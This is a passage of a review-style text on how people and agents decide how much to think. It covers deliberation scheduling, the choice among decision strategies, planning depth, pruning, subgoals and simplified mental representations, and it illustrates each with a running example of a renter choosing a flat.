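Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* compares deliberation scheduling with Russell and Wefald's approach. A deliberation scheduler divides a stretch of time among procedures whose usual performance it knows. Russell and Wefald's agent instead decides at every moment whether to think or act. It can respond to each result as it comes in, but it has to estimate the value of computation repeatedly.

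An agent may also have to decide when to begin thinking. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026), a paper about language models, gives an example with made-up timings. Four pieces of evidence arrive one second apart, the input ends at four seconds, and an answer is due half a second later. If the processor knows the question from the start, it can keep a running count of what matters, which takes 1.25 seconds of work. If the question comes only at the end, counting then would take too long. The processor can instead index everything as it arrives, which always produces an answer in time but takes 3.25 seconds of work. Or it can guess the question and count accordingly, which gives a correct answer on time in 60% of cases if 60% of its guesses are right. If the processor can do only 2.75 seconds of work, indexing is no longer possible and guessing becomes the best of these methods.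 Zhang adds that waiting is rational when the processor is more useful for other tasks.

### The price of a minute

The figure of 0.8 a minute in the renter's table is the opportunity cost of her time, or its value in the best other use. The flat and the removal firm show where such a figure comes from. When she divides 25 minutes between them in the best way, the least useful five-minute block she spends gains 3, and the best block she leaves out would gain 2.5. Suppose she instead considers the two decisions separately, sets the opportunity cost of five minutes at 2.75, and spends a block only if it gains more than that. She will spend 15 minutes on the flat, because the next block there gains only 2.5, and ten on the removal firm, because the next block there gains only 1.5. This is the best schedule, and she reaches it without comparing the two decisions.

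If she had only 15 minutes, she would use the five-minute blocks that gain 20, 10 and 6. The minimum gain that justifies five more minutes of thinking would then lie between 5 and 6, about twice as high as before. A busy person should therefore think less about each decision than an equally clever person with a free afternoon and as much at stake.

Hay and colleagues applied this reasoning to a program for the board game Go, which chooses moves by simulating the rest of the game many times. A simulation skipped now can be used at a later move, so the program should run one now only if it is worth at least as much as an extra one later. They were not sure that this later value could be estimated accurately, so they found a fixed value by trial. Their program stopped simulating when no further simulation seemed worth that much, and saved the rest of its allowance for later moves. With 10,000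 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games on a small board against the standard method of choosing simulations. The advantage was largest at medium allowances. With very few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, an extra one later added little.

For people, thinking takes up more than time. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that computer scientists who are short of time often use more computing power, while a person has a single brain of fixed capacity for every problem. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore count any mental resources that a strategy occupies until it finishes as part of its opportunity cost. For example, the renter cannot follow a telephone call while she holds five rents in her head.

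The harm from taking time to think can also change suddenly. An essay on Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, a decision that isn't very useful if it takes more than a few seconds. In such a case, a single second of delay may do more harm than any improvement in the plan could offset.

Working out the best amount of thinking also takes time, which starts the regress that critics object to. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask how an agent should divide its resources between metareasoning and the problem itself, since resources used for one are unavailable for the other. The renter's table suggests that finding the exact stopping time often brings little benefit. If a minute of her time is worth 0.8 points, stopping after ten minutes instead of 15 leaves her one point worse off, which is equivalent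 to losing a minute and a quarter. If finding the exact stopping time would take her longer than that, she does better to give every such choice ten minutes out of habit.

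## How people choose among decision strategies

The renter needs a method for comparing flats before she can decide how long to spend comparing them. She could score every feature of every flat and add up each flat's scores, or take the flat with the shortest commute. The same person often uses a careful method for one decision and a quick one for the next. In the 1980s psychologists began to test whether people match the method to the problem.

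### Counting the steps in a decision

Comparing strategies requires a common measure of effort. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986, published as a journal article in 1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson broke ten strategies into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option. They measured a strategy's effort by the number of steps it takes to reach a choice.

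They measured accuracy against two benchmarks, the best available option and a random choice:

relative accuracy = (value of the chosen option − value of a random choice) / (value of the best option − value of a random choice)

If the best flat is worth 80, a randomly chosen one is worth 50 on average, and a shortcut leads the renter to one worth 77, the shortcut's relative accuracy is (77 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.9.

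The researchers simulated each strategy on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The problems had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. An attribute can be a feature of a flat, weighted by its importance, or a possible outcome of a gamble, weighted by its probability. The weights were similar in some conditions and very unequal in others. The last two columns of the table show the results when a strategy had to stop after 50 steps and choose either the best option so far or a random one from those it had not yet eliminated.

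| Strategy | Procedure | Steps | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, unequal weights | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | Multiply each score by its weight, add up, take the highest total | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Equal weights | Add up the scores and ignore the weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | Take the best option on the most important attribute | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
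| Lexicographic with near-ties | The same, but go to the next attribute if scores are close | 79 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Elimination by aspects | Drop options below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then on the next | 87 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Majority | Compare two options at a time and keep the one that wins on more attributes | 148 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Satisficing | Take the first option that passes a cutoff on every attribute | 49 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
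| Elimination, then weighted adding | Eliminate until at most three options remain, then weigh those | 105 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Elimination, then majority | Eliminate until at most three remain, then use the majority rule | 89 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Random | Pick any option | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no time limit, the equal-weights rule achieved 89% of the possible gain with about half the effort of weighted adding when the weights were similar. When the weights were unequal, the lexicographic rule, a version of take-the-best for any number of options, achieved 90% with less than half the effort. Each rule did much worse in the other's conditions, so someone who wants good decisions with little effort has to switch between them.

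The limit of 50 steps made weighted adding one of the worst strategies. With eight options and eight attributes, it needs about 400 steps, or 50 per option, so it had time to evaluate only about one option. Strategies that looked at a little information about every option did better. Even with 100 steps, weighted adding scored lower than the lexicographic rule when the weights were unequal (0.80 versus 0.90). At 150 steps, the two scored about the same.

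These results come from problems that could include dominated options, which are no better than some other option on any attribute and worse on at least one. When these were excluded, the accuracy of satisficing and the majority rule fell below 0.1, and the equal-weights rule scored only 0.41 when the weights were similar. The lexicographic rule's accuracy hardly changed. If a letting agent has already removed the inferior flats from the list, the renter has to be more careful about which shortcut she uses.

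### Tracing what people look at

The strategies also use information in different orders. Weighted adding and the equal-weights rule work through one option at a time, while the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects compare the options on one attribute before moving to the next. An adaptable person should therefore search in a different order when the weights change.

To see whether people do this, Payne and colleagues gave 16 Duke University students 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible payoffs. The payoffs ranged from one cent to $9.99. The payoffs and probabilities were hidden in boxes on a computer screen. A box opened only while the cursor was in it, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Students saw each set of gambles twice, once with no time limit and once with a 15-second limit. At the end, they played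 one of their chosen gambles for real money.

The researchers scored the order of search from +1, for moving only between the payoffs of a single gamble, to −1, for moving only between gambles on a single outcome. When the four outcomes were about equally likely, the score averaged −0.12. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the score fell to −0.37, and the students spent 44% of their looking time on the most likely outcome, up from 34%. In the simulation, the spread of the probabilities affected each strategy's accuracy but hardly changed the effort it required. Saving effort therefore cannot explain why the students changed their order of search, and they seem to have taken accuracy into account.

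The time limit had a weaker effect on the order of search. With 15 seconds, students opened boxes 17 times instead of 35 and looked for 0.49 seconds at a time instead of 0.67. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. Their search score moved from −0.22 to −0.28, the direction that worked better in the simulation, but the change fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

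The students needed practice to work well under the limit. On the first 20 problems, their relative accuracy was 0.33 with the limit and 0.63 without it. On the last 20, it was 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it.

In a second experiment, ten students had a limit of 25 seconds. They spent less time on each item and looked at fewer items, but the order of their search did not change. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then drop the less important information, and change strategy only if that is not enough. This sequence is plausible, since speeding up doesn't require finding a new method, but the evidence for it is a comparison of two small groups.

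### Whether weighing everything is hard work

Payne and colleagues assumed, as a useful first approximation, that every elementary step takes the same effort. Later experiments show where this assumption fails. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch found that people can weigh all the attributes in about 1.5 seconds if the screen shows everything at once, as described in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026). Having people open boxes one at a time to see the information may make weighing look harder than it is.

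Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed studies that showed people all the facts, and found that the share who relied on a shortcut ranged from 0% to 81%. He suspected that the number of attributes explained part of this range, because people can take in about four objects at a glance but have to count larger numbers one by one. In his two experiments, people used a shortcut more often when there were more attributes. Those who tried to combine eight attributes were slow and made many mistakes.

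Having to rely on memory also affects which strategy people use. Pachur describes an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer in which 44% of people used take-the-best when they had to recall the facts, compared with 20% when the facts were on the screen. The renter may therefore find it easy to weigh rent, commute and size with three listings in front of her, but rely on a single feature when she compares the same flats from memory on the bus home.

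### Predicting what a strategy will earn

Nobody can choose a strategy by working out in detail how all ten would perform, since this would take longer than carrying out the most accurate one. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) propose that people instead predict each strategy's performance from a few features of the problem that are easy to see, such as the number of options, the highest probability and the range of payoffs. The predicted value of using strategy s is

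value(s) = predicted payoff of s − γ × predicted running time of s

where γ is the opportunity cost of a second. This applies the value of computation to a whole strategy. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the person revises the weights after using a strategy, according to what it earned and how long it took. She estimates γ from how much she has been earning per second.

Suppose the prize for the best choice is 10. A full calculation earns 9.5 on average and takes 20 seconds, while a shortcut earns 8.5 and takes 4 seconds. The calculation earns 1 more but takes 16 seconds longer, so the shortcut is better when a second is worth more than 1/16, or 0.0625. If a second is worth 0.05, the calculation nets 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and the shortcut nets 8.5 − 0.2 = 8.3. If a second is worth 0.1, they net 7.5 and 8.1.

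The shortcut may do better on some problems than on others. Suppose it earns 9.4 when one outcome is much more likely than the rest and 7.6 when the outcomes are about equally likely, and both kinds of problem are equally common. After deducting 0.05 for each second it takes, the shortcut is worth 9.2 on the first kind and 7.4 on the second. Someone who knows only the averages will always do the full calculation and get 8.5. If she looks at the probabilities first, she can use the shortcut on the first kind and the calculation on the second, and average (9.2 + 8.5)/2 = 8.85.

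A person who always used the strategy that looked best so far might never find out that another was better. In the model, she draws the weights at random from the values she considers plausible and uses the strategy that looks best under those weights. The range of plausible values is wide for a strategy she has rarely tried, so she will sometimes try it again.

### Testing the predictions

To observe which strategy people chose, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through the list and swaps neighbours in the wrong order. It is fast for lists that are short or nearly in order, but doubling the length of a reversed list roughly quadruples the work. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones, and doubling the length of the list slightly more than doubles the work. After practising on 11 lists, people chose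 a method for each of 18 new ones, knowing that they would have to sort one of them using the method they had chosen.

Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was faster, and for 30% of those nearly in order, where it was slower. Overall, 83% of the participants matched the method to the list, more than the 71% the model predicted.

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people gradually come to favour whichever strategy has worked best on average in their current environment. Their model fails in this case because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so someone who learned only averages would have kept using it for long reversed lists.

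Rieskamp and Otto's model does better on their own experiment, in which people made 168 choices between two investments and learned after each whether they had chosen well. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer far more often than weighing all five attributes, and for the other group the reverse was true. Both groups gradually moved towards the strategy that worked better for them. When Lieder and Griffiths fitted both models to these data, the mean squared error was 0.0018 for Rieskamp and Otto's model and 0.0043 for their own. They point out that both models included only two strategies, and that people may have used others.

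The same strategy was right on every problem a group saw, so the features of each problem helped little. The theories make different predictions when the two kinds of problem are mixed. In simulations with equal numbers of each, learning averages did no better than chance, while learning from features gave the right answer more than 60% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths report that a further experiment with such a mixture confirmed their model's prediction. People probably learn both ways, and averages are enough when the problems are all alike.

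Two other experiments tested whether people learn how much thinking is worthwhile. In one, people had a few minutes to win as many points as they could from a series of gambles. On some problems every payoff was between 990 and 1,010 points, so the best policy was to pick at random and move on. The share of problems on which people looked at any payoff fell from 37% to 19%, and they earned points faster.

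They might have become bored, so Lieder and Griffiths also tested the opposite situation. People first played for high stakes, which made small gambles a waste of time, and then small gambles became the only way to win points. The share of small gambles they examined rose from 49% to 59%, and they slowed from about 13 decisions a minute to 8. Boredom cannot explain this change. However, people still examined fewer of the gambles than the model did.

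### Letting a program find the strategies

All these studies began with strategies that psychologists had already thought of. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) instead used a program to find efficient strategies. The program used the learning method of Callaway and colleagues to estimate whether revealing another hidden payoff was worth the price.

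The researchers also gave the task to 2,368 people, who each made 20 choices among six gambles with four possible outcomes. The 50 conditions differed in the size of the payoffs, the spread of the probabilities and the fee for each look. A clustering program then grouped the patterns of looking, separately for the people and for the strategy-finding program.

Two of the program's four groups matched take-the-best and weighted adding. The third was the mixture of take-the-best and satisficing from Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths's smaller study. This strategy looks at payoffs for the most likely outcome and stops at the first good one. The fourth began in the same way and then checked the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. People's choices fell into the same four groups and a fifth, in which they chose a gamble without looking at anything.

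People mostly varied their strategies in the predicted directions. They used take-the-best more when one outcome was much more likely than the others, and they stopped at the first good payoff more often when each look was expensive. When looking was free, the program usually inspected nearly everything, but people often did not. Across all conditions, people looked 3.8 fewer times per choice than the program.

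They earned 57.1% as many points. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to using the wrong strategy for the problem, and more than half of that to gambling at random when it would have been better to look first. Another 7% came from carrying out the right strategy badly, and 7% from not choosing the best gamble given what they had seen.

The program would lose the remaining 23% if looking carried an extra hidden penalty, large enough to make it look as seldom as people did. That penalty may reflect the real effort of moving a mouse and taking in numbers, or people may have looked less than was good for them. The calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Each person saw only one condition, so the study shows that different conditions lead to different strategies, but not that one person switches between them. Payne's experiments provide better evidence of switching,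 though from far fewer people.

### Many strategies or one adjustable process

The same behaviour could come from a single process. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes a family of models in which a person gathers evidence bit by bit and chooses an option when the evidence for it passes a threshold. In 2004 Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins proposed that take-the-best and weighing all the evidence are the two extremes of such a process.

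Suppose the renter compares two flats on rent, commute and light, with weights of 4, 3 and 2. Flat A is better on rent and flat B on the other two. If her threshold is 4, she stops after checking the rent and takes A, as take-the-best would. If her threshold is 6, A's lead of 4 is not enough, so she keeps checking. The commute cuts A's lead to 1, and the light, the last attribute, puts B ahead by 1. She takes B, as weighted adding would. An observer might conclude that she had changed strategy, although only her threshold changed.

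Other single mechanisms can do this too. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, propose one that produces both take-the-best and weighted adding and could explain why stress affects the choice between them. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reports that trained models called ERMI used different heuristics depending on the statistical structure of the problems, and that these matched the heuristics people had used in the corresponding conditions of an earlier experiment. Krueger's program is another example, although its designers describe their results in terms of separate strategies. It only computes whether another look is worthwhile, yet its behaviour falls into four groups that resemble different heuristics.

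Choices alone are poor evidence of how people made them. Atun and colleagues illustrate this with job candidates whose scores on three attributes have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Suppose a recruiter uses only one attribute for each decision and picks it at random, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Over many decisions, the attributes will seem to influence her in the ratio 3:2:1, just as if she had weighed all three each time.

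Researchers can use response times to tell whether people weigh all the attributes or use one at a time. For example, one pair of candidates might have scores of 8, 2, 2 and 2, 8, 6, and another pair 6, 4, 2 and 4, 6, 2. The weighted averages differ by a third of a point in both pairs, so someone who weighs everything should find them equally hard. Someone who uses one attribute will see a gap of at least 4 points in the first pair and at most 2 in the second, so she should decide faster on the first. Atun and colleagues found that people's response times fitted rapid weighing of all the attributes, not the use of one at a time.

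This result is consistent with either one process or many, because a single process with a high threshold also weighs everything. Looking at when people stop searching is a better test. Take-the-best stops at the first difference, however small, and weighted adding never stops early. With an adjustable threshold, the renter should stop after a large early lead but continue after a small one, and a fact that reduces the lead should make her search longer.

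Changing a threshold affects how much a person looks at, but does not by itself explain the order of search, such as why Payne's students moved from comparing payoffs within a gamble to comparing gambles on one outcome. To explain that, a single-process model needs a second adjustable part that directs attention. Glöckner and Betsch found that adding an attribute can make people decide faster if it agrees with the others, which is another difficulty for models that take in facts one at a time. They explain this with a network that is also a single process, but it processes all the attributes at once, so there is no step-by-step search for a threshold to stop early.

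On both readings, people change how much information they use, and what they use it for, as the problem changes. The readings differ in what people have to learn. If people have many strategies, they must learn which one suits which problem, whereas if they have a single process, they must learn how to adjust it to each problem.

### When people do not adapt

People are much better at finding a suitable strategy for a new task than at giving it up when the task changes. Bröder and Schiffer (2006) had people choose between shares in an imaginary stock market and changed the payoffs after 80 choices, so that a different strategy became best. Most people kept using the old strategy, and a hint about the change helped only a little. Their decisions had become faster with practice and did not slow down after the change, which suggests they had stopped considering how to decide.

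Finding out which strategy works best may be harder than using it. In an earlier experiment, Bröder and Schiffer made take-the-best slightly more profitable than weighing everything. Without distraction, 60% of people used take-the-best. When people also had to count the nines in a stream of digits, only 26% did. The distraction seems to have kept them from noticing that the simpler rule earned more. If the main difficulty were the effort of weighing, the distraction should have pushed people towards that rule.

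Changing strategy also takes time. In *Switching between different cognitive strategies induces switch costs*, Weis and Kunde (2024) asked 108 people whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. A cue indicated whether to rotate one shape mentally or with the arrow keys. People took three to four seconds to answer, and about 100 milliseconds longer when the method differed from the one they had just used. When they could choose the method freely, the delay was about 230 milliseconds among those who switched reasonably often.

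This delay is too small to explain much inflexibility in slower decisions. In the example with the prize of 10, matching the strategy to the problem raised the average result from 8.5 to 8.85. If each second lowers the result by 0.05, a delay of 230 milliseconds lowers it by about 0.01. The delay from switching matters more when a decision takes only a second or two and the methods are almost equally good.

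When Weis and Kunde's participants could choose freely between mental rotation and another method, 23% never switched methods in 144 trials. Their switching costs had been no higher than other people's, and none of them gave such costs as a reason. The difference in speed between the two methods had been larger for them than for the others, and many said that mental rotation was easier or worked better. Using one method throughout may have been a sensible choice for these people.

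Other differences between people are harder to justify. In a 2003 experiment by Ben Newell and colleagues, 38% of participants kept buying a piece of information that was objectively useless. Bröder tested 15 personality traits that could plausibly be linked to people's preferred strategies and found no links. He did find that in settings where take-the-best paid better, the people who used it scored slightly higher on intelligence tests.

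## How far ahead people plan and what they leave out

Most of the choices in those experiments took a single step. When a decision takes several steps, each action determines which ones come next, so the work grows faster and there is more to leave out. Suppose the renter has three options at each of ten steps between giving notice on her old flat and moving into a new one. A full plan would compare 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of actions. She can reduce that number in several ways:

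| Shortcut | Sequences to compare | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | – |
| Look only five steps ahead | 243 | Something after the fifth step spoils the plan |
| Drop one of the three options at every step | 1,024 | A dropped option led to the best outcome |
| Plan to a halfway point, then from there to the end | 486 | The best route does not pass through that point |

She can also leave facts out of her picture of the situation. Each yes-or-no fact she ignores halves the number of states, so ignoring ten divides it by 1,024. But one of the facts she ignores might block her plan.

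### Looking fewer steps ahead

*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) illustrates how looking only one step ahead can lead to a lower score. Two players collect points on a branching path. At the first fork, the right branch is worth 64 points and the left one 16. A player who looks one step ahead goes right, finds at most 16 points at the next step, and ends up with 80. A player who looks two steps ahead sees that the left branch leads to 81 more points, goes left, and collects 97.

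In one experiment, people touched disks that scrolled down a screen. Larger disks were worth more, and each touch limited the next choice to the two disks above. At the slower of two speeds, people scored about as well as a program that looked four rows ahead and revised its plan after every step. Their scores were equally consistent with looking five rows ahead and revising the plan every three or four steps. At the higher speed, they looked less far ahead.

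*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Participants traced a path across a grid on their phones to collect a set of gems without crossing the same point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 problems and scored more for finishing sooner. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, which required planning a path through the next two to eight gems at once.

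The researchers wrote eight versions of a simple planning program that differed only in how many gems ahead they planned. They compared these with the moves 65 people made before first turning back. For each group of problems, the version that most often matched people best was the shallowest one that could solve them. People were less successful on problems that needed deeper plans, and their moves looked more random.

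So people seem to plan further ahead when they have to, but the experiment does not show how they know how far ahead to plan. They may judge this at a glance, or they may try short plans first and extend them until one works. They also tended to pass through well-connected points, even when these were not on the shortest path. Someone with an incomplete plan is less likely to reach a dead end this way.

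Practice increases planning depth too. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model explores the most promising line of play first, drops moves that look poor, and sometimes misses a pattern on the board. Its planning depth is the length of the main line it works out.

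Thirty people played the game over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which would give them an expected score of about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app.

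In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With 20 seconds, they planned an estimated 0.6 of a step further ahead than with 5, but they played no better. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the gain from planning further ahead.

The absolute depths are less certain than these changes. The model's estimates were four to six steps ahead, more than people reported themselves. The model often keeps searching when its choice is unlikely to change. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, but depth still rises with practice. Estimates for chess vary even more. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

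### Dropping branches

Ignoring some possible sequences of actions, which psychologists call pruning, can let a planner look further ahead along others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied a simple form of pruning, in which a person stops considering a sequence as soon as it includes a large loss.

Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Every move brought a fixed gain or loss, and each problem allowed between two and eight moves, so there were up to 256 possible sequences. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. In the group with the loss of 140, there was always a best sequence that avoided that loss, so ignoring the moves after it did no harm. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes took the large loss to reach the larger gain after it.

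Huys and colleagues fitted models in which a person's mental search can stop at any step. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. The chance of stopping after a large loss was no lower in the groups where doing so cost people money. The researchers conclude that this pruning is a reflex that people do not adjust to its consequences.

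A strong dislike of losses could lead to choices similar to those produced by pruning. For example, a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 totals +40. Someone who prunes the sequence at the loss values it at −100. Someone who considers both steps would have to treat the loss as −240 to reach the same value. People did give losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this did not account for their choices, and the models still had to include pruning.

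People did not always avoid large losses. In a three-step problem, they accepted a large loss when it led to a larger gain. When the same three steps came at the end of a five-step problem, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain. They therefore dropped good branches mainly when they had many others to consider.

They also made a mistake that planning a single step ahead would have prevented. One box often led to the gain of 140, but only if the person had another move left after reaching it. On their last move, people still went there about 40% of the time, losing 20 when they could have gained 20.

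People also prune by probability. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* describes a three-step task in which a risky action had one likely result, with a probability of 90% or 50%, and two less likely ones, which participants tended to ignore. If someone takes the risky action three times, a plan that covers only the likely results has one path instead of 27. Events will follow that path 73% of the time when the likely result has a probability of 90%, so the plan usually works, but only 12.5% of the time when the probability is 50%.

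A planner who drops a branch still needs an estimate of its value. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* uses values stored from past experience. Huys and colleagues added something similar to their own model, but it did not explain people's choices any better.

Snider and colleagues found no such pruning in the scrolling task. People's behaviour fitted a complete search of the next few rows, rather than simply chasing the largest disks or avoiding the small ones. This may be because touching a small disk still earned something, so no large loss could trigger the reflex, and because four rows with two options each make only 16 paths to search.

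### Making planning visible

These studies infer people's plans mostly from their choices, which are weak evidence here too. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) used a task with eight possible sequences of moves but more than 2.7 billion possible orders in which to think about them. The task was therefore designed to make people's planning visible as clicks.

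Participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each position was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability, but participants had to click a position to see its value. Each click took three seconds, and at first people could reveal only positions next to the start or next to a position they had already revealed. They could stop clicking and move at any time.

The researchers could not observe how much effort a click took, so they treated planning as a metalevel decision process and calculated the best strategy for each of a range of possible effort levels. This gave the highest average score possible for a given average number of clicks. The 95 participants scored 0.92 points below that maximum and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random.

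In this task the best strategy mostly explores whichever route looks best so far. People did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They were worse at deciding when to stop. The best strategy stops mainly when one route has a clear lead over the next best, but people gave that lead only about a third as much weight as the best strategy did.

A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses lay. It is best to check the start of every route if they lie at the first step, and to follow one route all the way before trying another if they lie at the end. People in each setting searched in roughly the right order. Where the large values lay at the end, people clicked past small losses to reach them, whereas someone who dropped every branch that began badly would have stopped. They had practised the task and knew that the early values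 hardly mattered. As in Krueger and colleagues' study of gambles, each person saw only one setting, so the experiment is not evidence that people switch between strategies.

In a third experiment, people could reveal any position at any time. When the large values lay at the end, they usually looked there first and planned backwards. When all positions were equally important, they strongly preferred to work forwards. 92.4% of their clicks followed from a position they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% under the best strategy. This habit did them little harm. In many natural settings, people have to work forwards anyway, because they can only discover what is reachable by imagining how they would get there.

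In seven of the experiments' eight settings, the best strategy predicted people's clicks better than combinations of known heuristics did. But revealed values stayed on the screen, so people did not have to remember them, and the result of every move was certain. People may fall further short of the best strategy when they plan in their heads and outcomes depend more on chance.

### Setting subgoals

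Planning to a halfway point works well when the two parts of a problem do not affect each other. *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making* gives the example of a trip by air. Once a traveller has booked her flight, she can choose between a train and a car to the airport without thinking about the rest of the trip. But she does need to think ahead when she packs, because what she needs depends on the weather at her destination and what she will do there.

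A person can also reuse a good subgoal. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models people as using one set of subgoals for all the tasks in an environment. The value of the set is averaged over those tasks and depends on both the quality of the plans and the time needed to compute them. Suppose the renter plans her route to every viewing through the central station. If this adds four minutes to her average journey but saves six minutes of planning with the map, the station is a good subgoal, even though going through it is a poor way to reach a flat round the corner.

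Subgoals also save memory. In *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, simulated agents tend to lose their place while they imagine long sequences. Agents that jump from one subgoal to the next, without imagining the steps between, can succeed where others fail. If each imagined step or jump carries a 10% risk of losing her place, the renter will get through ten steps only 35% of the time, but two jumps 81% of the time. She also needs less detailed knowledge, just as a chess player may know her chances against an opponent without being able to predict a single move.

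Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022), in *A space of goals*, point out that limits on information processing can favour longer routes that are simpler and safer. For example, a walker looking for a bridge in fog can aim well to the left of it. This makes her walk longer, but she knows to turn right when she reaches the river.

### Simplifying the picture

The shortcuts so far leave the planner's mental representation of the problem unchanged. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) argue in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people simplify the representation itself. In their account, called value-guided construal, people include the objects that improve their plan enough to justify the effort of keeping them in mind.

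Suppose the renter is about to cross a park on her way to a viewing. A locked gate on the direct path would delay her by ten minutes if she forgot about it, while a fallen tree in a far corner would not affect her route. If the effort of keeping an obstacle in mind is as bad for her as a one-minute delay, she should include the gate in her plan and leave out the tree. If she leaves out the gate too, she won't notice the problem with her plan until she reaches it.

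Ho and his collaborators tested this with mazes on a grid, in which people planned a route from a start to a goal around several walls. In one experiment, people then had to pick out where a particular wall had been. In two others, the walls were invisible until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could see which walls they looked at while planning. People remembered and inspected some walls much more than others, and the account predicted a good deal of this variation.

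But it is hard to see how anyone could find the best simplification. There are 1,024 ways to include or leave out ten walls, and the only exact way to value each one is to test its plan against the full maze. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, object that this takes more computation than planning with all the walls. Critics see the same regress in deciding how best to think.

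They propose that people build their mental picture while they plan. The renter first pictures only herself, the park and the far exit. She imagines walking along the direct path and glances at each stretch as she comes to it. When she notices the locked gate, she adds it to her picture and looks for a way round. She may forget the gate again once she has imagined passing it. She never has to decide whether the fallen tree matters, because her imagined walk never reaches it.

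Chen and colleagues re-analysed the maze data. Their account predicted the memory results only slightly better than Ho's, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 between predicted and actual results. It had a larger advantage in predicting which walls people inspected, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other.

A new experiment separated the accounts more sharply. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles, then recalled where the obstacles had been. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles, but these made no difference to which bucket it landed in. Other obstacles would change the bucket, but the ball had only about an even chance of hitting them. Value-guided construal, in which people keep what matters to the outcome, predicts that they will remember the second kind better. The "just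 in time" account, in which people add objects as their simulation meets them, predicts better memory for the first kind, which is what the experiment found. The "just in time" predictions correlated at 0.84 with people's memory, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65. The researchers had fixed both models' settings on an earlier experiment, so they could not adjust them to fit these results.

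A planner who builds the picture this way, considering only what lies along her first route, may settle for that route and never notice a better one. In simulations on 40 random mazes, the method still gave the best balance of route length, computation and memory under most assumptions about how heavily to weight each. When memory use counted for little and computation for a lot, taking in every wall at the start worked better. All these displays were also still and fully visible, with one moving object and few obstacles that mattered, whereas a person planning a house move cannot check the next stage by glancing at it.

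### When chess players stop to think

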